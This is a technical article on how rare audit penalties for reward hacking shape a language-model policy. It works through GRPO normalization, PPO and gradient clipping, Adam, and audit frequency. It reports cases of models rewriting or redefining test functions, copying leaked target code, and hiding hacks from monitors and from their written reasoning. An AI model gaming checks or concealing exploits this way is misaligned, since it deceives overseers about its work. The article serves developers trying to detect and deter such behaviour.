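# What a policy learns from a rare large penalty on a long trajectory

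## One audited output and the lessons it could teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining to improve how they follow instructions, solve problems and carry out long tasks with tools. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. Everything the policy produces in one attempt is a *trajectory*. This may be a single reply for a chatbot, but for a coding agent it is a long series of turns in which the policy writes text or a command and the environment returns a result, such as the contents of a file.

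A training run scores a very large number of trajectories, so the reward usually comes from a *quick check*, such as unit tests or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. Quick checks have flaws, and an *exploit*, or reward hack, is behavior that earns reward from the check without doing the intended task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment with such a flaw. Its grader runs a function called run_tests(), which the policy can define itself. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, learned to do this during training without any hint in its prompt.

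Exploits can account for a large share of the trajectories a run rewards. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which, on one set of coding tasks, the policy recovered the target code from copies left on disk in 12.33% of all trajectories and 42.84% of those that earned positive reward. The developers removed the leaks they had found. Removing a leak is better than penalizing its use when someone knows where it is, so penalties are best kept for the leaks that remain.

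A developer has to find an exploit before penalizing it. An *audit* is a more expensive and more reliable check on some of the outputs: a full hidden test suite, a strong model that reads the whole trajectory, or a person. When the audit finds an exploit, the developer replaces the reward for that attempt with a penalty. It is not obvious what the policy learns from this, because the penalty is one number for everything the policy did in the attempt.

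### From a score to a change in behavior

Most of the algorithms in use are policy-gradient methods. In their basic form, a training step collects outputs $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$ and moves the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the policy gives to output $y_i$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes this output more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the overall step size. The *advantage* $A_i$ measures how far the output scored above or below a baseline. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

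For a long trajectory the formula unfolds further. The probability of the whole is a product of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The conditioning text $y_{i,<t}$ includes whatever the environment returned before token $t$. The environment's responses add no terms to the sum, since they do not depend on $\theta$ once the policy's actions are fixed. If the trajectory has a single advantage, it multiplies every term. Each token still has its own gradient, so the same multiplier can change different tokens' probabilities by different amounts.

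GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided in the standard version by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division, *group normalization*, limits the size of the advantage that a single extreme penalty can produce. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

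The update does not encode why an output was bad or what the policy should have written instead. It also changes parameters that the policy uses on every other prompt. The penalty's effect on other behavior therefore depends on what the policy's internal representations of the penalized output and of other outputs have in common, which the person who set the penalty does not directly control.

### A coding agent caught at turn 31

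In this example, a coding agent has to repair a function that parses dates. It works for 40 turns and writes 20,000 tokens. Most of this is ordinary work, in which it reads files, tries a fix, runs the tests, and writes unusually long code comments. At turn 31, in about 60 tokens, it replaces the test function with one that passes any answer. A simple check runs the replacement and reports success. After turn 40, an audit checks the result against a protected copy of the tests and finds the exploit, and the agent receives a large penalty.

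The hack closely resembles the one Wong and colleagues observed, but the trajectory is much longer than a single answer to a programming problem. It is not long for an agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among actions, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to over 100 turns and mentions one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In the date-parsing case, the exploit makes up 0.3% of what the policy wrote.

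Some invented numbers show what the penalty does to the update. Suppose that GRPO samples eight attempts at this task, and that the cheap check gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The agent's attempt and three others pass, and four fail. Without an audit the mean is 0.5, and the exploit has an advantage of +0.5, exactly like an honest success. Now let the audit replace its reward of 1 with −10. The mean falls to −0.875. Leaving out group normalization, the advantages become:

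| Attempt | Reward after the audit | Advantage without the audit | Advantage with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caught exploit | −10 | +0.5 | −9.125 |
| Each of the three other passes | 1 | +0.5 | +1.875 |
| Each of the four failures | 0 | −0.5 | +0.875 |

The update strongly lowers the probability of the caught trajectory, as intended. But the penalty also lowers the baseline for the other trajectories, so the four failed attempts now count as better than average and the update makes them more likely. If one of the three other passes also replaced the test function and nobody audited it, the penalty on the caught trajectory has nearly quadrupled that pass's reinforcement.

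### Why audits are rare and penalties large

Audits are rare mainly because of their cost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that a stronger check usually exists but is too expensive to run on every output. The idea that severity can make up for rarity comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, a lower chance of conviction with a proportionally heavier punishment deters just as well and costs less to enforce. By that reasoning, a fine of 50 on 2% of outputs should deter as well as a fine of 5 on 20%.

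The same trade exists in policy gradients. Li and colleagues proved that, without group normalization, the expected update depends on an audit scheme only through the chance of auditing each exploit multiplied by the resulting change in its reward. Taken to its limit, this result would favor almost never auditing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar limit in a model from strategic classification, the study of people who adapt their behavior to a scoring rule. It finds that a firm that bears no harm from false accusations would drive the audit probability toward zero and the severity toward infinity. A developer does bear such harm, since a mistaken penalty trains the policy away from honest work. The expected update is also only an average, and a run with only a handful of caught exploits may end up far from it.

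### Six lessons that fit the same event

At turn 31 the agent gamed its reward. It did so by one particular method, during a date task, in heavily commented code, in the course of a great deal of activity, and in a way that the audit could detect. All of these descriptions are true of the penalized trajectory, so the penalty alone cannot single one out. They lead to different behavior later:

| Lesson | Replacing the test function | Other exploits | Honest work |
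|---|---|---|---|
| Stop gaming | Becomes rare on all tasks | Become rare too | Continues, and takes the place of exploits |
| Stop this particular exploit | Becomes rare on all tasks | Continue, and may grow | Continues |
| Avoid date tasks or long comments | Becomes rare only where dates or long comments appear | Follow the same pattern | Suffers on date tasks; comments shrink everywhere |
| Do less | Becomes rare | Become rare | Suffers everywhere: short attempts, few edits, early surrender |
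| Game where audits miss it | Disappears from audit results but continues in disguise | Continue wherever the audit is weak | Changes little |
| Learn nothing lasting | Returns after further training | Continue | Changes little |

A real policy can learn several of these lessons at once, to different degrees. Several are also hard to tell apart by the most obvious measurement, the number of replaced test functions on audited date tasks, because that number falls under every lesson except the last.

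There is some evidence that penalties can teach the broad lesson. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies a small arithmetic puzzle in which the policy can tamper with the target number instead of solving for it. The study applied a flat penalty whenever it detected hacking, then measured hacking on programming benchmarks outside the training data. For one 7-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty cut the hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one benchmark and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. But a policy penalized at each detection gets many more examples than an occasional audit supplies, so it is unclear how much a rare penalty would reduce hacking outside the training data.

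Models may also differ in how broadly they generalize a lesson. The research group EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, trained models on some types and tested them on the rest. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family generalized hacking to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which improved significantly on the held-out exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. These experiments trained models to use exploits, not to stop using them, so they are only indirect evidence about penalties. Still, if a model learns its exploits as separate habits, penalizing one would probably do little to reduce the others. The coding agent would leave the test function alone but might hard-code the expected answers to the visible test cases.

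Dates and long comments are *surface features* that accompanied the exploit but did not make it one. If the policy learns to produce fewer outputs with such a feature instead of fewer exploits, the result is *shallow avoidance*. This can happen because the shared multiplier gives the comment tokens the same negative advantage as the 60 tokens of the hack. Zhang gives a similar case, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it. GRPO probably protects the topic better than the style. All eight attempts in the group concern dates, and their advantages sum to zero, so the pushes on whatever they have in common tend to cancel. Long comments don't have this protection if only the caught attempt had them. However, a refusal to work on dates would score 0, and in the example above a score of 0 has a positive advantage.

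The same arithmetic favors doing less, because an agent that gives up at turn 5 has had few chances to be caught. *RLVP* (2026) calls the extreme case the "inaction trap" and reports that training with a penalty and no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every repetition. The date-parsing agent still earns reward for passing tests, which gives it an incentive to keep working. The effect would therefore probably be milder, with shorter trajectories and fewer risky edits, and most visible on hard tasks where honest success is unlikely anyway.

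A policy may also keep the exploit and lose only the signs that the check behind the penalty detected. This *concealment* requires no plan to deceive, because any variants of an exploit that escape the penalty keep their positive advantage and become more common. Wong and colleagues found that policies they penalized through a monitor often continued to hack in forms that the monitor missed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a related case from the safety report on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the policy's written reasoning, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, which would have suggested to someone reading only the reasoning that the penalty was working. However, solution characteristics associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

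Finally, the penalty may have no lasting effect. One update lowers the probability of the caught trajectory, but the next several dozen exploits pass without an audit, earn full reward, and raise it again. Li and colleagues started from a policy that hacked in about 24% of its training outputs, audited a third of the passing answers at random, and penalized the hacks they caught. Forty steps later the policy hacked in roughly half of its outputs. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that when 2% of outputs were audited, with a heavy fine, the judged quality of answers improved barely more than it did with no audits, but the share of reward gains not backed by real quality was halved. The audits did change the policy, then, but mostly in how much unearned reward it collected.

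## Setting the size of the penalty

How strongly the policy moves away from a caught exploit depends on more than the size of the penalty, such as a reward of −10. Several operations process the reward before it changes the parameters, and most of them exist to stop extreme values from destabilizing training. GRPO normalizes the advantages within each group. One clip then limits how far a batch can move each token's probability, another limits the length of the whole gradient, and the optimizer rescales the result. These operations reduce the effect of a very large penalty, and some of them also weaken the training signal from other outputs.

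### Group normalization puts a ceiling on the penalty

The advantage of −9.125 in the date-parsing example left out group normalization. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by grows with the penalty itself, so much of the penalty's size cancels. With the other seven rewards unchanged, the results for several penalties are:

| Reward for the caught exploit | Its normalized advantage | Each other pass | Each failure |
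|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | +0.94 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0 | −0.72 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| −1 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 |
| −10 | −2.45 | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| −100 | −2.47 | +0.37 | +0.34 |

Going from −1 to −10 strengthens the push against the exploit by about 39%. Going from −10 to −100 adds less than 1%.

Li and colleagues derive the limit. Let one of $K$ answers receive a very negative reward $R$ while the other rewards stay within a fixed range. The group mean approaches $R/K$, so the caught answer lies $(K-1)|R|/K$ below the mean and every other answer lies about $|R|/K$ above it. The variance, with the usual denominator of $K-1$, is then

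$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{K-1}\left[\frac{(K-1)^2R^2}{K^2} + (K-1)\frac{R^2}{K^2}\right] = \frac{R^2}{K}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma \approx |R|/\sqrt{K}$ removes $R$ altogether:

$$A_{\text{caught}} \to -\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} \to +\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

For $K=16$ these limits are −3.75 and +0.25. No set of rewards can give any answer a normalized advantage larger in size than the first limit, which is $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$ in general. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so one answer can lie far below the mean only if the others together lie equally far above it, and all of these deviations count toward the standard deviation. Some implementations compute the variance with a denominator of $K$ rather than $K-1$. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit for that version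 as $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 3.87 for 16 answers.

An ordinary failure can reach the same ceiling. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives a formula for the advantages in a group of correct answers with a few zeros added, and it gives exactly −3.75 for a single 0 among fifteen 1s. When all the other answers have equal rewards, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantage, so a caught exploit at −1000 gets the same advantage as an honest mistake at 0. The size never matters in groups of two, because normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

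An extreme penalty shrinks the differences in advantage among the rest of the group. Without an audit, the advantages of a pass and a failure in the date-parsing group differ by 1.87. With a penalty of −10 they differ by 0.27, and with −100 by 0.03. The update still pushes the policy away from the exploit, but it hardly distinguishes a correct date parser from a broken one. Li, Tian and colleagues measured this loss of contrast on saved rewards from groups of 16. When they shifted one reward by 16 standard deviations of the whole reward stream, only 3.6% of the contrast among the other 15 answers remained. When they put a smooth bound on each reward's distance from the group's center before normalizing, 52% remained.

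Any uncaught exploits are among those other answers. In a group of 16 with one extreme penalty, an uncaught exploit has an advantage of about +0.25, so the update still reinforces it. As one of four passes in an unaudited group, it would have had an advantage of +1.68. A heavy penalty therefore weakens the reinforcement of uncaught exploits in the same group, but it weakens the reinforcement of honest passes just as much.

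The ceiling also defeats the standard statistical remedy for rare audits, *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides the correction by the probability of an audit so that the average reward is the same as if every output had been checked. Li and colleagues work through an example from the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. A pass earns 1.2, the intended reward for a caught exploit is −0.8, and the audit checks 28% of passes, so a caught exploit receives 1.2 − 2/0.28 ≈ −5.94. In a group of eight with four exploits, one of them caught, and four failures at 0.2, the advantage is −2.42 for the caught exploit, +0.59 for each uncaught one, and +0.17 for each failure. Summing the exploits' advantages, dividing by eight, and averaging over all possible audit outcomes gives +0.016, compared with −0.468 if the audit checked everything and +0.468 if it checked nothing, so the weighting removes nearly all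 the reinforcement on average but doesn't reverse it.

The same arithmetic undoes Becker's trade between severity and frequency. In the date-parsing group, with the other seven attempts unaudited, the exploit's expected advantage under the two fines compared earlier is:

| | No audit | Fine of 5 on 20% | Fine of 50 on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalization | +0.50 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| With normalization | +0.94 | +0.28 | +0.87 |

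Both schemes discourage the exploit only when advantages are not normalized. With normalization, the rare, severe penalty has almost no effect. A larger penalty would not help, because the caught attempt's normalized advantage cannot fall below −2.47. In this group, the audit has to check the exploit at least 27% of the time before the exploit's expected advantage becomes negative. The required rate would be 50% if the exploit were the only attempt that passed, and 12.5% if seven of the eight attempts passed.

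### Without normalization a few outputs dominate

A developer can drop the division and use $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this as preserving the true scale of reward differences. Dropping the division also helps when rewards are dense and noisy, because normalization can magnify meaningless differences between answers. With a penalty, the advantage keeps almost the full size of the penalty. In the date-parsing group, a reward of −100 instead of −10 changes the caught attempt's advantage from −9.1 to −87.9.

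The audit study by Wang and colleagues reports advantages from real training. It used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt and does not normalize the difference. Each step used 64 prompts with 8 answers each, and the penalty was proportional to the amount by which an answer's unearned reward exceeded a tolerance. Without audits, the lowest advantage was −1.3. It was −7.5 with mild penalties on 20% of outputs and −28.7 with penalties ten times as large on 2%, although the expected penalty was the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few penalized samples dominated each update and that this partly explains the poor results of rare, severe audits.

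A penalty doesn't have to be very large to dominate an update. Suppose a batch has 256 outputs whose gradients have equal length but point in unrelated directions, and 255 of the outputs have advantages of size 1. The gradients of those 255 mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √255 ≈ 16 times as long as one of them. If the remaining output has an advantage of −30, it contributes more than all the others together. In that step the policy learns mostly from one trajectory, including whatever it contains besides the exploit. Real gradients are not completely unrelated, so the imbalance would usually be smaller.

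### The clip on probability ratios

GRPO takes its next safeguard from an older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). Generating outputs is expensive, so developers often take several optimizer steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the outputs. For each token, the ratio $\rho$ is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and training maximizes

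$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

When the advantage is negative, the clip stops the push against a token once its probability has fallen by 20%, but doesn't limit the push if its probability has risen. With $A=-1$ and $\rho=0.7$, the two candidates are −0.7 and −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, which doesn't depend on $\rho$, so the gradient is zero. With $\rho=1.5$, the candidates are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so the full gradient remains. Some implementations add a second clip for tokens whose probability has risen. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies one at a ratio of 10.

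Clipping only partly limits the effect of a large penalty, because it removes later gradients but does not undo a step that went too far. Suppose an advantage of −1 lowers a token's log-probability by 0.05 per optimizer step, and training reuses the same output several times. A token that started at a probability of 0.5 reaches 0.39 after five steps, where clipping stops it. With an advantage of −10, the first step takes the token to 0.30, well past the clipping boundary.

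At the first optimizer step on a batch, all ratios are 1, so the clip has no effect. Li and colleagues took only one step per batch in their programming environment, so the clip never limited the penalty there. Many runs that take several steps split the batch into mini-batches and use each output once. The clip can then remove a token's gradient only if earlier steps, on other outputs, have moved that token's ratio out of range. In the *Two Clocks* experiments, which used eight steps per batch, this happened to roughly one token in a thousand at the higher learning rates and to fewer than one in five thousand at the lowest. The ratios also return to 1 with each new batch, so the clip limits the change per batch but not over a run.

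For long trajectories, it matters whether the algorithm clips the probability ratio per token or per answer. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes one ratio per answer from the average change in its tokens' log-probabilities. One GSPO run in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* clipped this ratio to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. For the date-parsing agent's 20,000 tokens, the lower limit corresponds to a total change in log-probability of −6, which makes the trajectory about 400 times less likely. If the entire change fell on the 60 tokens of the hack, each would drop to only about 90% of its earlier probability before clipping stopped the update, compared with 80% under per-token clipping.

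### The clip on the gradient's length

After adding up all the contributions in a batch or mini-batch, most training code limits the length, or norm, of the result. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the rule: if the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, replace it with

$$\tilde g = g\cdot\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold without changing its direction. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a typical threshold is 1.0, with the length computed over all parameters together, and one bad batch in reinforcement learning can produce a gradient 100 times the normal length.

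Gradient clipping protects the model from a huge step, but it shrinks every output's contribution by the same factor. Suppose the ordinary outputs in a batch together produce a gradient of length 1, exactly at the threshold, and a penalized output adds a component of length 30 in an orthogonal direction. The total has length √901 ≈ 30, so clipping divides everything by about 30, which leaves about 1 for the penalized output and 0.03 for everything else. With a penalty ten times larger, the penalized output still contributes about 1, but the rest contribute only 0.003. Above the threshold, the policy learns no more about the exploit from a larger penalty, and it loses nearly everything else it could have learned from the batch.

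The thirtyfold loss applies when the penalized output's gradient is thirty times as long as the combined gradient of the others. If it is only thirty times as long as each of the other gradients, the loss depends on the number of outputs. With the threshold at the usual length of the sum, the other contributions shrink to about half their size in the batch of 256 above, and to about one-eleventh in a mini-batch of 8.

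Small mini-batches nevertheless limit the damage an outlier can do. *EasyPPO* (2026) shows that, for a fixed clipping threshold and a fixed total number of outputs, the influence of one outlier grows in proportion to the mini-batch size. The proof concerns PPO's critic, a network that predicts rewards, but the algebra applies to any gradient clipped this way. An outlier in a single batch of 256 outputs can dominate the whole update, but if those outputs are split into 16 mini-batches of 16, it can dominate only one of the 16 steps. The drawback is that smaller mini-batches have noisier gradients.

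Another option is to clip each output's gradient before adding them up, which shortens the caught exploit's gradient and leaves the others unchanged. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) found this more effective than clipping the batch gradient when training AlexNet, an image-recognition network. One reason is that single gradients can be much longer than their average, so a threshold on the average may miss an outlier. With per-output clipping, increasing a penalty would have no further effect once its gradient reached the threshold. The method is also harder to implement for large models, because ordinary training code doesn't compute the separate gradients.

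A developer can check how the penalty affects updates by comparing the gradient norm, before clipping, on steps with and without a caught exploit. If the norm jumps well above the clipping threshold whenever the audit catches an exploit, the penalty is dominating those updates, and clipping is shrinking the contribution from the rest of the batch.

### What a spike does to Adam

The last stage is the optimizer, usually Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

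$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

The parameter then moves by $\alpha\, m/\sqrt{v}$, apart from a correction that matters early in training. Common settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. Multiplying all gradients by ten multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by ten, so the step stays the same. Scaling up every reward in a run, including the penalty, therefore has no effect under Adam, and only the size of the penalty relative to the other gradients can matter.

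A rare penalty produces a larger gradient than those before it, so its size still has some effect on the step. Take a parameter whose gradient has fluctuated between −1 and +1, so that $m$ is near 0 and $v$ is near 1. A spike of 30 raises $m$ to 3 and $v$ to 1.9, and the step is 3/√1.9 ≈ 2.2 times the learning rate. A spike of 300 raises $m$ to 30 and $v$ to 91, and the step is 3.1 times the learning rate. A penalty ten times as large therefore produces a step 44% larger. The step can be at most $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate, a limit Kingma and Ba derive for a gradient that was zero at every earlier step. With $\beta_2=0.99$, which Li and colleagues used in their programming environment, the maximum step equals the learning rate.

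The spike also stays in the averages. Because $m$ shrinks by only 10% per step, the parameter keeps moving in the same direction for some time, and the total movement is about ten times the first step. $v$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step, and while it is large, it makes every later step smaller. Right after the spike of 30, ordinary gradients have 27% less effect than they did before it. Right after the spike of 300, they have about a tenth of their earlier effect, and 1,000 steps later still only about a sixth. The larger penalty would therefore slow learning in the parameters it touched, including any later learning about the same exploit, long after it had stopped moving them.

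Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, show the same asymmetry in a simulation with a single spike: $m$ recovered after about 50 steps, while $v$ was still inflated after more than 200. They also found natural spikes in the pretraining of small language models, some of them 1,000 times the typical gradient, and setting these spikes to zero improved the final model. The damage to $v$ is the same here, but that fix doesn't carry over directly, because a pretraining spike is an accident, whereas this one contains the lesson the developer wanted to teach.

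In practice, gradient-norm clipping happens before the Adam update and prevents most of this effect. If the gradient norm is usually 0.5 and the clipping threshold is 1, Adam never receives a gradient with more than twice the usual norm. An individual parameter can still receive an unusually large gradient if the penalized output's gradient is concentrated on that parameter.

### How far below a failure a caught exploit should score

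If most of a huge penalty is lost or does harm, it helps to know how small the penalty can be. The quick check gives a reward $a$ to an output that passes and $b$ to one that fails. Li and colleagues show that $b$ is often too lenient for an exploit that the audit catches, although it is the obvious choice because the audit has established that the output is a failure.

Consider a group in which all $k$ passing answers are exploits and the other $K-k$ answers are failures. Before any audit the mean is $b+(a-b)k/K$, so each exploit has the advantage

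$$a - b - (a-b)\frac{k}{K} = (a-b)\,\frac{K-k}{K}.$$

Now let the audit catch every exploit and replace $a$ with some value $c$. The same calculation gives $(c-b)(K-k)/K$. If $c=b$, this is zero. All the answers now have the same reward, and the group contributes nothing to the update. The policy has lost the reinforcement it would have received, but nothing pushes it away from the exploit, and every exploit that escapes the audit elsewhere still pushes it closer. To turn the original push into an equal and opposite one, $c-b$ must equal $-(a-b)$, which gives

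$$c = 2b-a.$$

This *reflected penalty* lies as far below the failure reward as the pass reward lies above it. In the programming environment, a solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing the tests, so $a=3.5$, $b=0.5$ and $c=-2.5$. For a group of 16 with four exploits and twelve failures, the advantages are as follows:

| Reward for each caught exploit | Exploits, not normalized | Failures, not normalized | Exploits, normalized | Failures, normalized |
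|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +2.25 | −0.75 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 (partial discount) | +1.125 | −0.375 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | −2.25 | +0.75 | −1.68 | +0.56 |
| −25 | −19.1 | +6.4 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

As the normalized columns show, cutting the exploits' reward from 3.5 to 2.0 does not weaken their reinforcement at all, because normalization scales the remaining difference back up to its old size. Any reward clearly below 0.5 has the same effect as −2.5, so even 0.4 would be enough. In a fully audited group like this one, the normalized values depend only on whether a caught exploit scores above or below a failure. In training, with the same eight groups audited at each step, the reflected penalty $2b-a$ eliminated the exploit, but a reward of $b$ did not.

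Suppose the group of 16 contains four exploits, two honest passes and ten failures. The honest passes keep the mean above 0.5, so a caught exploit with a reward of 0.5 has an advantage of −0.375 without normalization. The failures have the same advantage, so the update discourages cheating no more than honest failure. If the exploits instead get a reward of −2.5, their advantage is −2.625 and the failures' advantage is +0.375. Exactly reversing an exploit's advantage in a mixed group requires a reward of $2\mu-a$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward of all the answers that are not exploits. Here $\mu=1$, so the reward is −1.5, and each exploit's advantage goes from +1.875 to −1.875. The developer can compute this reward only after auditing every passing answer in the group.

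A penalty of any size has no effect if all 16 answers in a group are exploits and the audit catches them all, because they then receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. For the penalty to move the policy toward a different answer, the group must contain at least one, even if that answer failed.

In the date-parsing example, where a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the reflected penalty is −1. With group normalization, this works much better than the −10 in the original example. It gives 71% of the largest possible push against the caught attempt, and the gap between a pass and a failure keeps three quarters of its original size. The four failures also keep a negative advantage, whereas −10 gave them a positive one.

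A larger penalty makes most sense without normalization, where it can compensate for exploits that the audit misses by chance. In the date-parsing group, the exploit's expected advantage becomes negative once the reward for a caught exploit falls below about −0.7 if the audit checks a third of the outputs, or below about −28 if it checks 2%. A reward of −28 would bring back the problems with dominant outputs and gradient spikes. Increasing the penalty does not help with exploits that the audit cannot recognize.

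The final table shows the effect of multiplying an already large penalty by ten. Each row covers one algorithm or operation, except the last, which combines three of them, as a typical GRPO run does.

| Algorithm or operation | Does a tenfold larger penalty increase the push against the caught exploit? | Effect on the rest of the update |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with group normalization | Hardly: from −2.45 to −2.47 in the date-parsing group | The gap between passes and failures shrinks from 0.27 to 0.03 |
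| GRPO without normalization, plain gradient steps | Yes, almost tenfold: from −9.1 to −87.9 | The other attempts' advantages rise too: failures go from +0.9 to +12.1 |
| PPO clip, first step on a batch | Yes, in full, since the clip cannot act yet | None |
| PPO clip, later steps | Not for tokens already below $1-\varepsilon$; yes for the others | None directly |
| Gradient-norm clipping, threshold already exceeded | Hardly: the length of the step is fixed | The other outputs' contributions shrink about tenfold |
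| Adam, single spike, no gradient clipping | A little: from 2.2 to 3.1 times the learning rate | Later steps on the same parameters stay several times smaller for more than 1,000 steps |
| GRPO with normalization, gradient-norm clipping and Adam | Hardly: normalization has removed the difference before the other two act | The gap between passes and failures shrinks as in the first row |

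## Deciding how often to audit and which outputs

Since a larger penalty adds so little in most training setups, a developer who wants a stronger effect has to run more audits or choose better where to run them. The argument for running few was that a heavier fine makes up for a lower chance of detection. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, restate that argument for a trained model. An output earns $r_A$ if it is honest or escapes the audit, and $r_M$ if an audit finds misbehavior. Misbehavior also brings some extra benefit $\Omega$. With an audit probability of $p$, honest work has the higher expected reward when

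$$p\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega.$$

Only the product of frequency and severity matters in this condition. Agarwal and colleagues add a complication for systems in which the auditor is itself a model that learns when an audit is worth its cost. At the equilibrium of their game the auditor checks with probability $\Omega/(r_A-r_M)$, so doubling the gap between the two rewards halves the number of audits and leaves deterrence where it was. (The equilibrium is generally not stable, so a real pair of models may not settle there.)

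### The noise in a rare fine

The condition above concerns averages. Suppose that an audit catches each exploit with probability $p$ and imposes a fine $F$, and that the developer keeps the expected fine $pF$ at a constant $c$. The fine on any one exploit is then $F$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and its variance is

$$pF^2 - (pF)^2 = c^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For $c=1$, this is 4 when the audit checks 20% of outputs and 49 when it checks 2%. The table shows how the difference affects a run with 512 outputs per step, 1% of which are exploits.

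| | Fine of 50 on 2% | Fine of 20 on 5% | Fine of 5 on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the fine on one exploit | 49 | 19 | 4 |
| Exploits caught per step | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| Chance of catching none in 20 steps | 13% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| Standard deviation of total fines over 100 steps, relative to their mean | 31% | 19% | 9% |

At 2%, the audit catches an exploit about once in ten steps. The noise eventually averages out, but the 2% scheme needs about twelve times as many exploits as the 20% scheme to reach the same precision, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. Between catches, about 49 exploits receive full reward, and the updates that reinforce them can raise the exploit rate before the next penalty.

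Rare audits also catch few kinds of exploit. If one method accounts for a tenth of all exploits, the 2% scheme catches it about once every 100 steps, and the 20% scheme about once every 10.

### Frequent mild fines against rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues trained policies under these three schemes. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that answered ordinary chat prompts, and the low-compute check was a reward model built on the same base model. The audit score was the average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, and it also served as the standard of true quality. Unearned reward was the low-compute score minus the audit score, with both on a common scale. An audited output received the audit score minus $F$ times any unearned reward above a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 10% of the original policy's outputs exceeded it.

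The exploits here vary in degree, unlike replacing a test function. Without audits, the policy learned to add formatting that the reward model overvalued. It also invented details in 97% of answers to questions about nonexistent studies, laws and other things, up from 83% before reinforcement learning.

Training lasted 600 steps. Because the audit score was part of the training, Wang and colleagues used different models as judges. The judges compared the trained policy's final answers on 300 prompts with those of the policy before reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they preferred the trained policy's answer. Each result is an average of three runs, except the one with full audits, which is an average of two.

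| Scheme | Outputs audited | Judged win rate | Share of reward gain that was unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audit score only, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
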